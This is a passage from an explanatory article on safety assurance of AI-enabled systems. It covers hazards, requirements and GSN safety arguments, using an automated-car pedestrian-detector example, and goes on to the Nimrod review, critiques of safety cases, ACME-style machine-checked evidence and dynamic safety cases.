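# Model-based iterative assurance of AI systems: how hazards, models, evidence and safety arguments are linked and kept up to date

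## What hazards, models, evidence and safety arguments are, and how they connect

Model-based iterative assurance is a way of building justified confidence that a system containing artificial intelligence is acceptably safe in a stated context. Engineers write down explicit models of the system and its surroundings, and use them to look for dangers, set requirements, choose tests and organise the safety argument. When a test, an incident or a redesign shows that something was wrong or missing, they revise all of these. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025), written for a symposium in 2026, describes the approach in these terms and recommends using causal models, which show what influences what. The parts of the approach are older; for example, safety engineers have drawn arguments as diagrams of claims and evidence since the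 early 1990s.

### From harm back to a requirement

Consider an automated car with a forward-facing camera. One software component is machine-learned, meaning that developers trained it on labelled pictures instead of writing rules for it. This component draws a box around each pedestrian it detects. Other software works out where each pedestrian is heading and applies the brakes if the pedestrian's path crosses the car's.

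*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written largely at the US Department of Defense, defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that can lead to harm. If the harm is an injured pedestrian, one hazard is the car holding its speed towards a person in its path. The person may step back unhurt, so whether harm follows depends on the surroundings. A hazard is therefore best understood as a state of the system that can lead to harm in some surroundings. Kapusta and colleagues define risk as the combination of a mishap's severity and its probability. The same hazard, equally likely, carries less risk at walking pace in a car park than at 50 km/h on a main road because the injury would probably be less severe.

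A missed detection comes even earlier and is not yet a hazard, because a radar may detect the person the camera missed. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a method from the University of York, tells developers to account for such backups, since they can reduce what the machine-learned component must achieve alone.

To find out when the hazard can arise, engineers need descriptions they can analyze. A system model describes how the camera, the detector, the tracking software and the brakes work together. An environment model describes the car's surroundings, including people, light, road surface and other traffic. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which the makers intend the car to operate, such as town streets at up to 50 km/h. The environment model describes what can happen within those conditions.

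A small calculation shows how a requirement comes out of these. A car travelling at speed *v*, whose brakes act after a delay *t* and then slow it at a rate *a*, needs this distance to stop:

*d = vt + v²/2a*

The delay is part of the system model. Road grip, which limits *a*, is part of the environment model, and the ODD sets the maximum *v*. If the delay is half a second and a wet road limits braking to 3 metres per second squared (both values are invented for illustration), the car needs about 39 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 55 metres from 60 km/h. A car that detects a pedestrian 50 metres away can therefore stop in time from 50 km/h but not from 60 km/h.

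This yields a safety requirement, a statement of what the system or one of its parts must do to control the risk from a hazard. The AMLAS guidance uses the same distance in its own example: when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detection component shall identify pedestrians "on or close to the crossing in their correct position". That wording would suit any technology. Developers then have to turn it into something they can measure on a neural network. The guidance offers several such measures:

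- no box more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would hold the whole pedestrian
- positions within 5 pixels of the true one
- the presence of any person in the defined area identified with an accuracy of at least 0.93
- all of this across the range of lighting that the system meets in operation, and whatever the person's pose.

A pedestrian detector's per-frame detection rate does not by itself determine how often the car fails to brake. Suppose the detector misses 7% of pedestrians in any single camera frame. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the same person in ten consecutive frames would be about three in a trillion. The actual chance is higher, because whatever hides a person in one frame, such as a dark coat, usually hides that person in the next. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found that published safety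 arguments for perception components lacked the step that derives the detector's required score from what the whole car must do, and they proposed a template for it.

### A small safety argument

Evidence is anything that bears on whether the car is safe, such as test results, analyses and records from the road. A claim is a statement that can be true or false and needs support. An assumption is a statement the argument relies on without supporting it. A safety case combines these into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Some engineers call it an assurance case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) adds that it should be both a document and a shared understanding among the people involved of how to manage safety and show it.

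Regulators have begun to ask makers of driverless cars for safety arguments. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and keep monitoring and reporting performance after deployment. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as built around a safety-case approach.

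Many engineers draw their safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that originated at the University of York. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club's Assurance Case Working Group, is the reference for it. GSN has six core elements. A goal, drawn as a rectangle, states a claim. A strategy, a parallelogram, explains how a claim follows from the claims beneath it. A solution, a circle, refers to an item of evidence. Context fixes the scope of a claim, an assumption is a statement the author has deliberately left unsupported, and a justification gives the reason for a choice. One kind of arrow means "supported by" and the other "in the context of". The arrows may not form a loop, so no claim can support itself.

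A fragment for the pedestrian detector might run as follows, with invented figures:

- Goal G1, the top claim: within its ODD, the car poses an acceptably low risk to pedestrians.
- Context C1, attached to G1: the ODD covers town streets at up to 50 km/h, wet or dry, by day or under street lighting.
- Strategy S1, beneath G1: argue over each hazard to pedestrians that the analysis found.
- Assumption A1, attached to S1: the analysis found all credible hazards to pedestrians.
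- Goal G2, beneath S1: the risk that the car holds its speed towards a pedestrian in its path is acceptably low.
- Goal G3, also beneath S1: the risk that the car stops and then moves off while the pedestrian is still in front of it is acceptably low.
- Solution Sn1, beneath G2: in the test, the detector found 4,760 of 5,000 pedestrians at 50 metres, or 95.2%.

The result passes the threshold of 0.93, which gives G2 some support. It doesn't support G3, so the author should mark G3 with the hollow diamond that GSN uses for claims that still need an argument. G2 also needs evidence beyond Sn1, because a pedestrian the detector finds is still at risk if the tracking software loses her. Real safety cases are far larger than this one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for the machine-learned part of a pedestrian emergency braking system, reports that the AMLAS process produced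 34 separate items of safety evidence.

G1 depends on A1 because, if the analysis overlooked a hazard, G2 and G3 could both be true and G1 false. The GSN standard uses a sentence almost identical to A1 as its own example of an assumption. An assumption attached to a strategy applies to the whole argument beneath it. Drawing A1 as an oval with a letter A only puts it where a reviewer can challenge it. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group states that the notation documents an argument and does not establish its truth.

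### Three meanings of "model"

Readers from different fields understand the word "model" differently, so a sentence such as "the model was wrong about reflective clothing" could refer to any of three faults.

To a machine-learning developer, it means that the neural network missed people in such clothing. The network is the core of the machine-learned component. The AMLAS guidance uses "ML model" for the mathematical network and "ML component" for the network installed on the computer that runs it in the car. The difference matters for testing because speed also depends on the hardware, so nobody can check a time limit on the network alone.

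A safety engineer would take the sentence to mean that the description of the car's surroundings left out reflective clothing. The engineer's model of the system or environment may be a diagram, a set of equations, such as the one for stopping distance, or a simulation. People build it to reason about the car, and it need not run in the car.

Engineers can also store the argument itself as structured data instead of as a drawing. Computer scientists call the scheme for such data a data model. The SCSC publishes a mapping from GSN to a wider standard for assurance cases, the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel. The mapping turns a GSN assumption into a claim with a field set to "assumed", so a program could list every assumption in a case. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, 2025) provides a more recent data model built on the GSN standard. A clerical error in this data, such as a record that ties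 a daytime test to a claim about night driving, would have real consequences.

### The links as questions

Keeping hazards, models, requirements, tests and claims together is only useful if someone can trace the links between them. Each link gives a reviewer a question to ask the engineers.

| Question | Answer for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Which model shows that this hazard can occur? | The stopping-distance model: on a wet road at 50 km/h, the car cannot stop in time for a person first detected less than 39 metres away. |
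| Which requirement answers it? | Identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing at 50 metres, with an accuracy of at least 0.93. |
| Under which modelled conditions did the engineers run the test? | Wet and dry streets, by day and under street lighting, with pedestrians in ordinary clothes. |
| Which claim does the result support? | G2, and only the part of G2 that depends on detection. |
| On what assumption? | That the people in the test resemble the people on the road in every respect that affects the detector. |

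When the engineers have no answer, they have found a gap. If no requirement addresses a hazard, nobody has committed to controlling it. A test that isn't tied to a claim may have been expensive without supporting any part of the safety argument.

The question about test conditions is the easiest to skip, because a percentage looks complete without it. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, the journal account of AMLAS, that a safety claim holds only for a particular system, role, environment and set of hazards. A score also doesn't show which errors matter. In an example from the AMLAS guidance, misreading a 40 mph sign counts as one error whether the detector reads it as 30 or 70, but reading it as 70 is much more dangerous.

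### What a failed test can change

So far, we have reasoned from hazards to requirements to tests. When a test fails, we also have to reason backwards, and how far depends on why it failed.

If the detector misses people in rain, and the environment model already includes rain, the requirement is still valid but the detector does not meet it. Paterson and colleagues describe the usual response: engineers analyse the conditions in which the detector failed, tighten the robustness requirements if necessary, gather more data and retrain. If the detector instead misses people because of something that no variable in the environment model represents, retraining may fix the misses. But the hazard analysis used the same model, so it omitted the situations in which the missing variable matters, and assumption A1 is in doubt.

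Something close to this happened in tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body that rates cars. Its standard night test used dummies in black shirts and blue trousers. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes tests of three 2023-model cars, each approaching an adult dummy at 25 mph, in which researchers varied the dummy's clothing and the street lighting. The Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 did not slow at all for a dummy with reflective strips on its limbs, although the CR-V had earned the second-highest rating, "advanced", in the standard night test. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one.

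The effect of clothing also depended on the lighting. Under the brightest street lighting, the Mazda slowed by an average of 84% for a dummy in black and 62% for one in a reflective jacket. With no street lighting, it did better with the jacket, so an engineer could not fix the environment model by adding a fixed penalty for reflective clothes.

These were braking aids in cars with human drivers, and IIHS did not establish why two of them failed. It is also unclear from the test whether the manufacturers' models included reflective clothing, but the standard rating test held clothing fixed. Later tests by the motoring association AAA suggest that the problem persisted in 2025. AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* reports 60% avoidance at night, up from zero in 2019, but the effect of high-visibility clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss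 of detection.

For the pedestrian detector, such a result would require engineers to revisit most of the safety argument. They would add reflective clothing to the environment model and consider who wears it, including road crews, who stand in the carriageway far from any crossing. Repeating the hazard analysis with road crews included may reveal a new hazard, in which the car steers around a row of cones and into the space where people are working. The engineers would then need a steering requirement, new tests and a new goal alongside G2 and G3. The AMLAS guidance covers this step in general terms, stating that developers shall feed newly found failure modes back into the safety assessment of the whole system.

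The old test result would not have revealed the problem. If 20 of the 5,000 pedestrians had worn reflective strips and the detector had missed all of them, they would have made up 20 of its 240 misses, and the overall detection rate would still have been 95.2%. Engineers can find such a group only by counting its results separately, which they can do only if they have thought to model that condition.

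Accidents sometimes reveal what engineers left out. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle operated by Uber killed a woman who was crossing a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Fortune (2019), citing the investigators, reported that radar detected her about 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software changed its classification of her several times and failed to predict that her path would cross the car's. The investigators wrote that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The 50-metre requirement from the AMLAS example has a similar limit. It covers people on or close to a crossing, so a detector could pass every test derived from it and still be used in a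 car that makes no provision for people who cross elsewhere.

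## 1998–2026: from written arguments to software that tracks what a change affects

When investigators find that a design made no provision for people who cross elsewhere, engineers must work out which parts of the safety argument the omission undermines. In the early 1990s this was slow because most safety cases were long prose documents. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) traces safety cases to the nuclear industry of the 1950s and the theory behind them to the 1990s. In that decade Tim Kelly and John McDermid at the University of York, and Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield at the consultancy Adelard, made the argument an explicit part of the safety case. They built on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's study of how people justify claims outside formal logic.

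Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, describes a marked shift in European regulation from compliance with prescriptive codes to requiring developers and operators to argue that their systems were acceptably safe. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, in *Safety Case Development*, observe that safety cases were becoming larger, more complex and more costly to produce.

### What an explicit argument shows

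*Safety Cases*, a set of lecture slides by Kelly (2011), explains that even when evidence is sound, its completeness is hard to judge if it is scattered and nobody has written down the argument that connects it. The developers may have the argument in their heads, but the regulator knows the product less well.

Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (2001) gives an example safety argument for a computer-based control system. The top claim is that the system is safe. It rests on the claims that the engineers have eliminated or sufficiently reduced every hazard they identified, and that they developed the software with a rigour that suits those hazards. Lower in the argument, a mathematical proof supports the claim that hazard H1 cannot occur, and fault trees support numerical limits on the probability of hazards H2 and H3. A fault tree works backwards from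 an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

A reviewer can see from the diagram that both branches depend on the same list of hazards, so a hazard missing from the list would weaken both. In a prose safety case, the reviewer would have to compare chapters to find this out.

### Following a change through the argument

Kelly and McDermid were mainly concerned with how a safety case is maintained after its first version. They identified four difficulties from the literature and from discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, which funded the work. Engineers did not always recognise that a small change mattered. They had trouble seeing its indirect effects, and they seldom justified how much of the safety case they had chosen to revise. They often lacked a record of the assumptions behind the original claims.

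Kelly and McDermid's procedure has five steps, three to assess the damage and two to repair it. It begins when someone recognises that a regulation, a design, a piece of evidence or the way people use the system has changed. Some changes are easy to overlook, such as how drivers respond to a buzzer in British trains that warned them when they had passed a signal at danger. A safety argument may assume that drivers respond to the buzzer. If it sounds more often than necessary, drivers may learn to cancel it without thinking, and the assumption becomes false even though the equipment has not changed.

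In the second step, the engineer finds the element of the diagram that the change calls into question and marks it with a cross. For example, if a component fails more often than predicted, the engineer marks the failure analysis that contains the prediction.

The third step follows the consequences along the arrows. A challenge to a goal, strategy or solution spreads to whatever that element supports, to whatever supports it, and to its context. A challenge to a context element or an assumption spreads more widely, to every element that refers to it directly and everything beneath those elements, because lower claims inherit the context of higher ones.

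Suppose the maker of the automated car described earlier wants to raise the top speed in its operational design domain from 50 to 60 km/h. The speed limit is part of context C1, which belongs to the top goal, so these rules flag the whole fragment of the argument.

| Flagged element | What the change does to it |
|---|---|
| G1: the car poses an acceptably low risk to pedestrians | The claim now covers a faster car and needs fresh support. |
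| S1 and A1: argue over each hazard, assuming the analysis found them all | The analysis may have missed hazards that arise only at higher speed. |
| G2: the risk that the car holds its speed towards a pedestrian is acceptably low | On a wet road the car now needs about 55 metres to stop, but the requirement covers detection at 50 metres. |
| Sn1: the detector found 95.2% of pedestrians at 50 metres | The result is still correct, but it concerns too short a distance. |
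| G3: the risk that the car moves off towards a pedestrian is acceptably low | Probably nothing, because the car starts from rest. |

The rules identify potential effects, and an engineer must decide which are real. Kelly and McDermid therefore call the approach pessimistic. They suggest writing a justification beside each element the engineer judges unaffected, so that later readers can see why, for example, nobody revised G3.

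The fourth step is to choose a repair, such as weakening the requirement, restricting the context or finding more evidence. The engineers might keep the old limit of 50 km/h on wet roads, or test the detector at 60 metres. They might also fit a lens with a longer range, but such a lens usually has a narrower field of view, so the camera could miss a person standing at the corner of a stationary car, which would undermine G3. A repair can therefore require the engineers to repeat the procedure.

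Finally, the engineers start the repair at the highest damaged claim, restate it if necessary, and work down until they reach evidence again.

Kelly and McDermid apply all five steps to the control system of a nuclear reactor, which must respond within five seconds. Two results supported the claim that it does. An analysis of the program's code gave a worst-case response time of 2.7 seconds, and the longest time measured in tests was 2.4 seconds. The analysis tool later turned out to have a flaw. The engineers could have relied on the tests alone, but the argument would have been weaker, since the system could take longer to respond than it did in any test. Kelly and McDermid recommend correcting the tool and repeating the analysis, and they point out that the new analysis still assumes the instruction times are correct.

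If the new result were 2.9 seconds, the engineers would have to restate the claim that contains the old figure, but the five-second claim above it would still hold. Kelly and McDermid compare such a safety margin to a car's crumple zone, because it absorbs a change before the change spreads upwards. Independent kinds of evidence for the same claim also help, as the tests did here.

Kelly and McDermid acknowledge that the procedure is limited because a goal structure records only some of the dependencies in a safety case. A fault tree, for example, may use failure rates from a separate analysis of component failures. When those rates change, the fault tree is out of date, but no arrow in the argument connects the two documents. Similarly, nothing in the car's GSN fragment connects the top speed to the 50-metre requirement, so an engineer notices the conflict only by remembering the stopping-distance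 formula.

### The Nimrod safety case

Tracing a change also does little good if the original safety case misrepresents the risk. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had escaped into a compartment containing a duct that carried very hot air. The flaws behind the accident dated from design work in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

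The Nimrod aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up its safety case between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the official review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led that review, *The Nimrod Review*, and published it in October 2009. Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, shows that the safety case listed the fire hazard from the hot duct, as H73, but that BAE Systems had never properly assessed it. The company left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", H73 among them, and did not disclose how many when it handed over its work. The ministry's team later rated H73 "Tolerable", which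 Haddon-Cave considered plainly wrong. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the BAE Systems reports.

Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. One of the warnings came in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod while the safety case was still being prepared. In the first step of Kelly and McDermid's procedure, someone would have had to recognise this rupture as a challenge to the safety case, and the later steps depend on that recognition.

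In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped draw up the safety case, and that very few of them knew it existed. He also warned about GSN, having seen diagrams several yards long whose complexity he thought gave false comfort. He cited a trap that Kelly had described in 2008, in which a goal states that the engineers have acceptably mitigated all identified hazards, with a reference to the hazard log as its support. For the Nimrod, such a goal would have pointed to a log in which two in five hazards were open.

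Haddon-Cave nevertheless recommended keeping safety cases. He wanted the armed forces to write them in-house, give operators and maintainers a major role, and call them "Risk Cases", because they are meant to manage risk, not assume safety. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, according to *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), a statement issued that December. The MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, a British military manual on aircraft safety cases, uses the Nimrod as an example of common pitfalls.

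### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the fault lies in the task of proving a system safe. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she writes that "there is always a way to argue that something is safe". Because of confirmation bias, people who set out to prove a system safe will focus on evidence that it is, and will interpret what they find in that light. She concludes that certifiers should not base their decision on an argument for safety.

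She prefers an analysis that starts from a model of how a system is controlled and searches for ways that control could fail. It can find accidents in which every component works as intended. By her account, one analysis of a US missile defence system found so many ways a missile could launch inadvertently that testing and deployment stopped for six months.

The Nimrod accident supports part of Leveson's objection, because the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case assumed from the start that it was safe, and they missed the fatal risk. But she overstates the investigation's findings when she writes that it placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave also blamed old design flaws, neglected fuel leaks, budget cuts and reorganisation, and wrote that good safety-case work would have prevented the loss.

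Peter Wilkinson, who had worked for the British offshore safety regulator and helped develop its safety-case regime, replied to Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepts her point about confirmation bias and says it is why the British and Australian offshore regimes put so much weight on rigorous challenge by a regulator. He rejects her statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. He writes that she gave no source for it and that the published North Sea data do not support it.

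Wilkinson's remedy depends on the reviewer having the time, skill and independence to examine the argument properly. A regulator who reads it closely may well catch problems that its writers did not want to see. But the Nimrod safety case also had an appointed challenger, QinetiQ, which approved it without reading it.

Habli and colleagues at York concede more in their reply. They dismiss some criticisms, such as the idea that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. They also describe the evidence for the value of safety cases as poor, with most of it coming from literature reviews, interviews and accounts of individual projects. The evidence for most other safety activities is similarly limited, because major accidents are rare and nobody builds the same aircraft twice to compare two methods. Habli and colleagues therefore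 propose comparing safety cases with rival approaches, such as detailed rules for each industry, to see which makes better use of the same money and effort.

Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is more pessimistic, and cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias. The bias can also affect maintenance, because the engineer who decides which flagged elements a change really affects may have written them, and has a reason to hope that none are affected. To counter this, some later methods require authors to record defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim.

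### Links that software can follow

Kelly and McDermid found that engineers needed software to apply their procedure to all but trivially simple arguments. Their tool, the Safety Argument Manager, prompted an engineer to consider each element that a change might affect. But it followed only the arrows in the diagram. A GSN solution merely names a document, so the diagram stays the same when the document's contents change.

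The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), the Object Management Group's data standard, provides the missing connection. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes three relevant types of SACM package. Argument packages hold the claims and the reasoning between them, and terminology packages define the terms. Artifact packages hold records of other files, such as design models and test reports, including each file's location and format. Evidence in the argument can cite one of these records, and the record can contain a rule for a program to run on the file.

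In 2015, Richard Hawkins and colleagues had instead started with argument patterns, which are templates with blanks in them. A simple pattern might be "The risk from {hazard} is acceptably low." Their weaving model records which kind of item in the design data fills each blank. Software can then go through the hazard log and write one goal for each hazard.

If the car's engineers added a hazard to their log, such as the car steering into a space where road crews are working, the software would add a goal for it. Nobody would have to redraw the link, because it connects the template to the category "hazard" rather than to individual hazards. A hazard missing from the log would still have no goal. According to Wei and colleagues, the approach brings design information into the argument but does not let engineers go from a claim back to the design files and check them.

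NASA's tool AdvoCATE also fills in argument patterns, using a table that maps parts of the argument to data about the system. Its patterns have two levels, one leading from hazards to safety requirements and the other from requirements to evidence. Engineers translate the requirements into formal logic by hand, and a program called AUTOCERT then uses an automatic theorem prover to check that the code satisfies them. When the design changes, AdvoCATE can fill in the pattern again with the new data, but if the safety claim changes, an engineer has to redo the translation. Wei and colleagues, who built a competing tool, say that AdvoCATE cannot evaluate the design files an argument refers to.

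### An underwater vehicle whose argument checks its own evidence

ACCESS is a method for developing a system around a machine-readable safety case, and ACME is its software tool. Wei and colleagues demonstrated both in a scenario where an autonomous underwater vehicle does maintenance work in an enclosed pond. The two main hazards they considered were a collision and a splash that endangers workers and equipment around the pond.

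A program called the Last Response Engine sits between the operator and the autopilot. It keeps a register of obstacles and can slow the vehicle or steer it away from them. The engineers described the program's behaviour as a state machine, a model that lists a controller's modes and the conditions for moving between them. In the main operating mode, the vehicle travels at maximum speed. The program switches to a high caution mode when the vehicle's horizontal speed is at least 0.1 metres per second and the nearest fixed obstacle is within a set distance.

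The safety case contains a goal about this behaviour. When the program detects a fixed obstacle nearby, it should tell the autopilot to switch to high caution mode and slow down to 0.1 metres per second. The claims beneath this goal include the following:

- the program enters high caution mode if there is a risk of collision
- it sends the command to slow down
- it cannot deadlock, meaning that it cannot get stuck in a state from which it can do nothing further.

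To support the claim about entering high caution mode, the engineers create a record of the state machine file and attach a short program to it, called a validation rule. The rule looks up the relevant transition and tests whether its condition compares the speed with 0.1 and the obstacle's distance with the set limit. The solution beneath the claim cites the record. If someone deletes the transition or changes its condition, the rule fails the next time an engineer evaluates the safety case, and ACME marks the error so the engineer can see which claim has lost its support.

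The claim that the program never deadlocks depends on every state the program can reach, so looking up one transition is not enough to show it. The solution for this claim cites a theorem written for Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. During evaluation, ACME sends the theorem file to an Isabelle server and reads the reply. Wei and colleagues deliberately introduced an error to show what happens when a check fails. In their diagram of the argument, a marker on the solution beneath the deadlock claim shows that the proof failed.

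Rules can also do arithmetic. One reads a spreadsheet of possible hardware faults in the power supply of the vehicle's proximity sensor, and calculates how well the design copes with single faults:

*SPFM = 1 − (rate of dangerous faults that no safety mechanism catches) / (rate of all faults in safety-related parts)*

The rule requires the single point fault metric (SPFM) to exceed 0.9. In the part of the spreadsheet that Wei and colleagues print, safety-related parts fail a total of 129 times per billion hours, and 8.5 of these failures go uncaught. The metric is therefore about 0.934, which passes. This result depends largely on error correction in one microcontroller, which catches 99% of its memory faults. If a cheaper part caught only 90%, the uncaught rate would rise to 17.5 and the metric would fall to about 0.864. If an engineer entered that change in the spreadsheet, the next evaluation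 would show that the evidence no longer met the requirement.

The same technique would help with the automated car. A rule could calculate the stopping distance from the top speed, the delay and the road grip, and check that it doesn't exceed the distance in the detection requirement. After the change to 60 km/h, the check would fail because the stopping distance would be 55 metres and the requirement only 50, so nobody would have to remember the formula to notice the problem.

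An engineer has to run ACME's evaluation or schedule it to run at intervals, so ACME does not send a warning as soon as someone edits a file. Wei and colleagues list automatic impact analysis, with version control for the safety case and the design files, as future work. They built a version that reruns the rules every 50 milliseconds while the vehicle operates, but tested it only with simulated data.

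The tool can also translate the whole argument into Isabelle's language and check its logical integrity. The translation labels claims that still need support, including the claim that someone has validated the software against the state machine. Until there is evidence for that claim, the deadlock proof covers only the model, and the vehicle's software could behave differently.

Engineers also have to review the rules themselves. Wei and colleagues write that the rule for high caution mode checks transitions t4, t5 and t6, but the program they print looks up t4, t6 and t7. A rule can also test only what people have recorded. A rule that no hazard may remain open would have shown that the Nimrod safety case still had open hazards at handover, but hazard H73 would probably have passed once the project team had rated it tolerable.

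Wei and colleagues tested whether ACCESS saves time by asking three safety engineers of similar expertise to develop the same two subsystems. One wrote text documents, one used models with general-purpose tools, and one used ACME.

| Way of working | Power supply unit (minutes) | Navigation unit (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Text documents | 505 | 1,143 |
| Models with general-purpose tools | 262 | 502 |
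| Models with ACME | 87 | 105 |

These totals somewhat understate the gap, because the engineer with text documents could not do the last two of the seven steps, which concern operation. For the first five steps on the power supply, the times were 505, 185 and 83 minutes. Most of the saving came from checking the design files and evaluating the safety case, which together took 380 minutes by hand and four minutes with ACME. Four minutes leaves little time to write new rules or proofs, so most of it was probably spent running checks.

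The experiment used only one engineer for each way of working, so it cannot separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the person. Wei and colleagues also measured time but not quality. They did not plant faults in the designs to see which engineer would find more, although the purpose of a safety case is to find faults.

### Everyday practice and missing links

Most companies do not work this way. In a 2015 survey cited by Wei and colleagues, Sunil Nair and colleagues found that practitioners mostly check by hand whether evidence is complete and what a change affects. Some had no traceability information to help them. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a systematic literature review, describes the process in industry as still manual, error-prone and expensive. Habli and colleagues found few published reports of organisations reusing argument patterns, which the weaving approach depends on.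 They attribute the lack of reports mainly to how few people publish their experience.

One obstacle may be how practitioners see safety cases in general. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports that, when the study began, little was known about what safety experts thought of the benefits and difficulties. Habli and colleagues point out that manual work on a safety case, which researchers often treat as a weakness, may be useful because it makes engineers think hard about their system. A tool that fills in the argument for them could remove that benefit.

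The review of maintenance research also found that the available methods flag more elements as affected by a change than the change really affects. Kelly and McDermid chose this deliberately, because an unnecessary check does less harm than a missed hazard. In a safety case with thousands of elements, however, an engineer who has dismissed a hundred harmless warnings may pay less attention to the next one, like the train driver with the buzzer. Researchers have tried to make the warnings more specific. For example, *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat, Graydon and Bate, 2014) proposes a method that highlights how a change affects the evidence.

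Missing warnings are harder to deal with, because software that traces a change to the claims it affects can only follow links that someone has recorded. Suppose an update to the car's tracking software makes it wait for more camera frames before it accepts that an object is a pedestrian. This reduces false alarms, but lengthens the delay before braking from 0.5 to 1.4 seconds. At 50 km/h on a wet road, the car now needs about 52 metres to stop, more than the 50 metres the requirement allows. If an engineer typed 0.5 into the stopping-distance model and nobody linked that number to the tracking software's settings, the validation rule will still use the old delay, calculate a stopping distance of 39 metres and pass.

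Engineers could use a language model to look for such omissions. Since 2023, researchers have experimented with language models that draft safety arguments or suggest objections to them. Someone who knows the tracking software would still have to confirm that a suggested link is real. Engineers could also find the longer delay by comparing records of how quickly the car brakes on the road with the half second in the model.

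## 2015–2024: measurements from operation enter the safety case

Someone will notice a longer delay in the braking records only if they compare the records with the safety argument. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center and Ibrahim Habli of the University of York proposed making this comparison a permanent part of the safety case. In what they called a dynamic safety case, engineers use data from operation to keep the argument under review for as long as the system is in use.

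Kelly and McDermid's maintenance procedure starts when someone recognises a change, and Denney, Pai and Habli wanted monitoring to prompt that recognition. This departs from the usual purpose of a safety case, which is to win approval before a system enters service. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes the traditional view that engineers should rarely have to update the argument, and that an update once the system is operating means the argument was invalid to begin with.

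### The four activities

*Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, Habli's lecture slides on the 2015 paper, illustrates the need with pages from a Boeing 757 handbook, first as printed and then with pilots' annotations. A safety case that cites the printed procedure may not describe what crews do.

Habli gives dynamic safety cases four attributes: continuity, proactivity, computability and updatability. Continuity matters because safety depends on how people operate the system as well as on its design. Proactivity means looking for precursors of hazardous behaviour as well as for faults and failures. Computability means that engineers can assess their current confidence from operating data, which probably requires much automation. An updatable argument may be unfinished if it is well formed and its open tasks are marked.

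The work itself consists of four activities, shown here with the automated car's braking delay:

- Identify: engineers look for sources of uncertainty in the argument and tie each one to something measurable. The half-second delay in the stopping-distance model is one such source.
- Monitor: they collect data on it, in this case the time between a pedestrian's first appearance on camera and the braking.
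- Analyse: they check whether the data have crossed a threshold, and update their confidence in the claims that depend on it.
- Respond: they change the system, the way people operate it, or the argument.

Engineers can write some responses in advance as update rules. In one of Habli's examples, an argument assumes that traffic density stays below a limit. If density reaches the limit, software removes the branch of the argument that depends on this assumption. Another rule creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence when confidence in a claim falls too low. Habli left open how to choose the uncertainties that matter most.

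### Safety performance indicators

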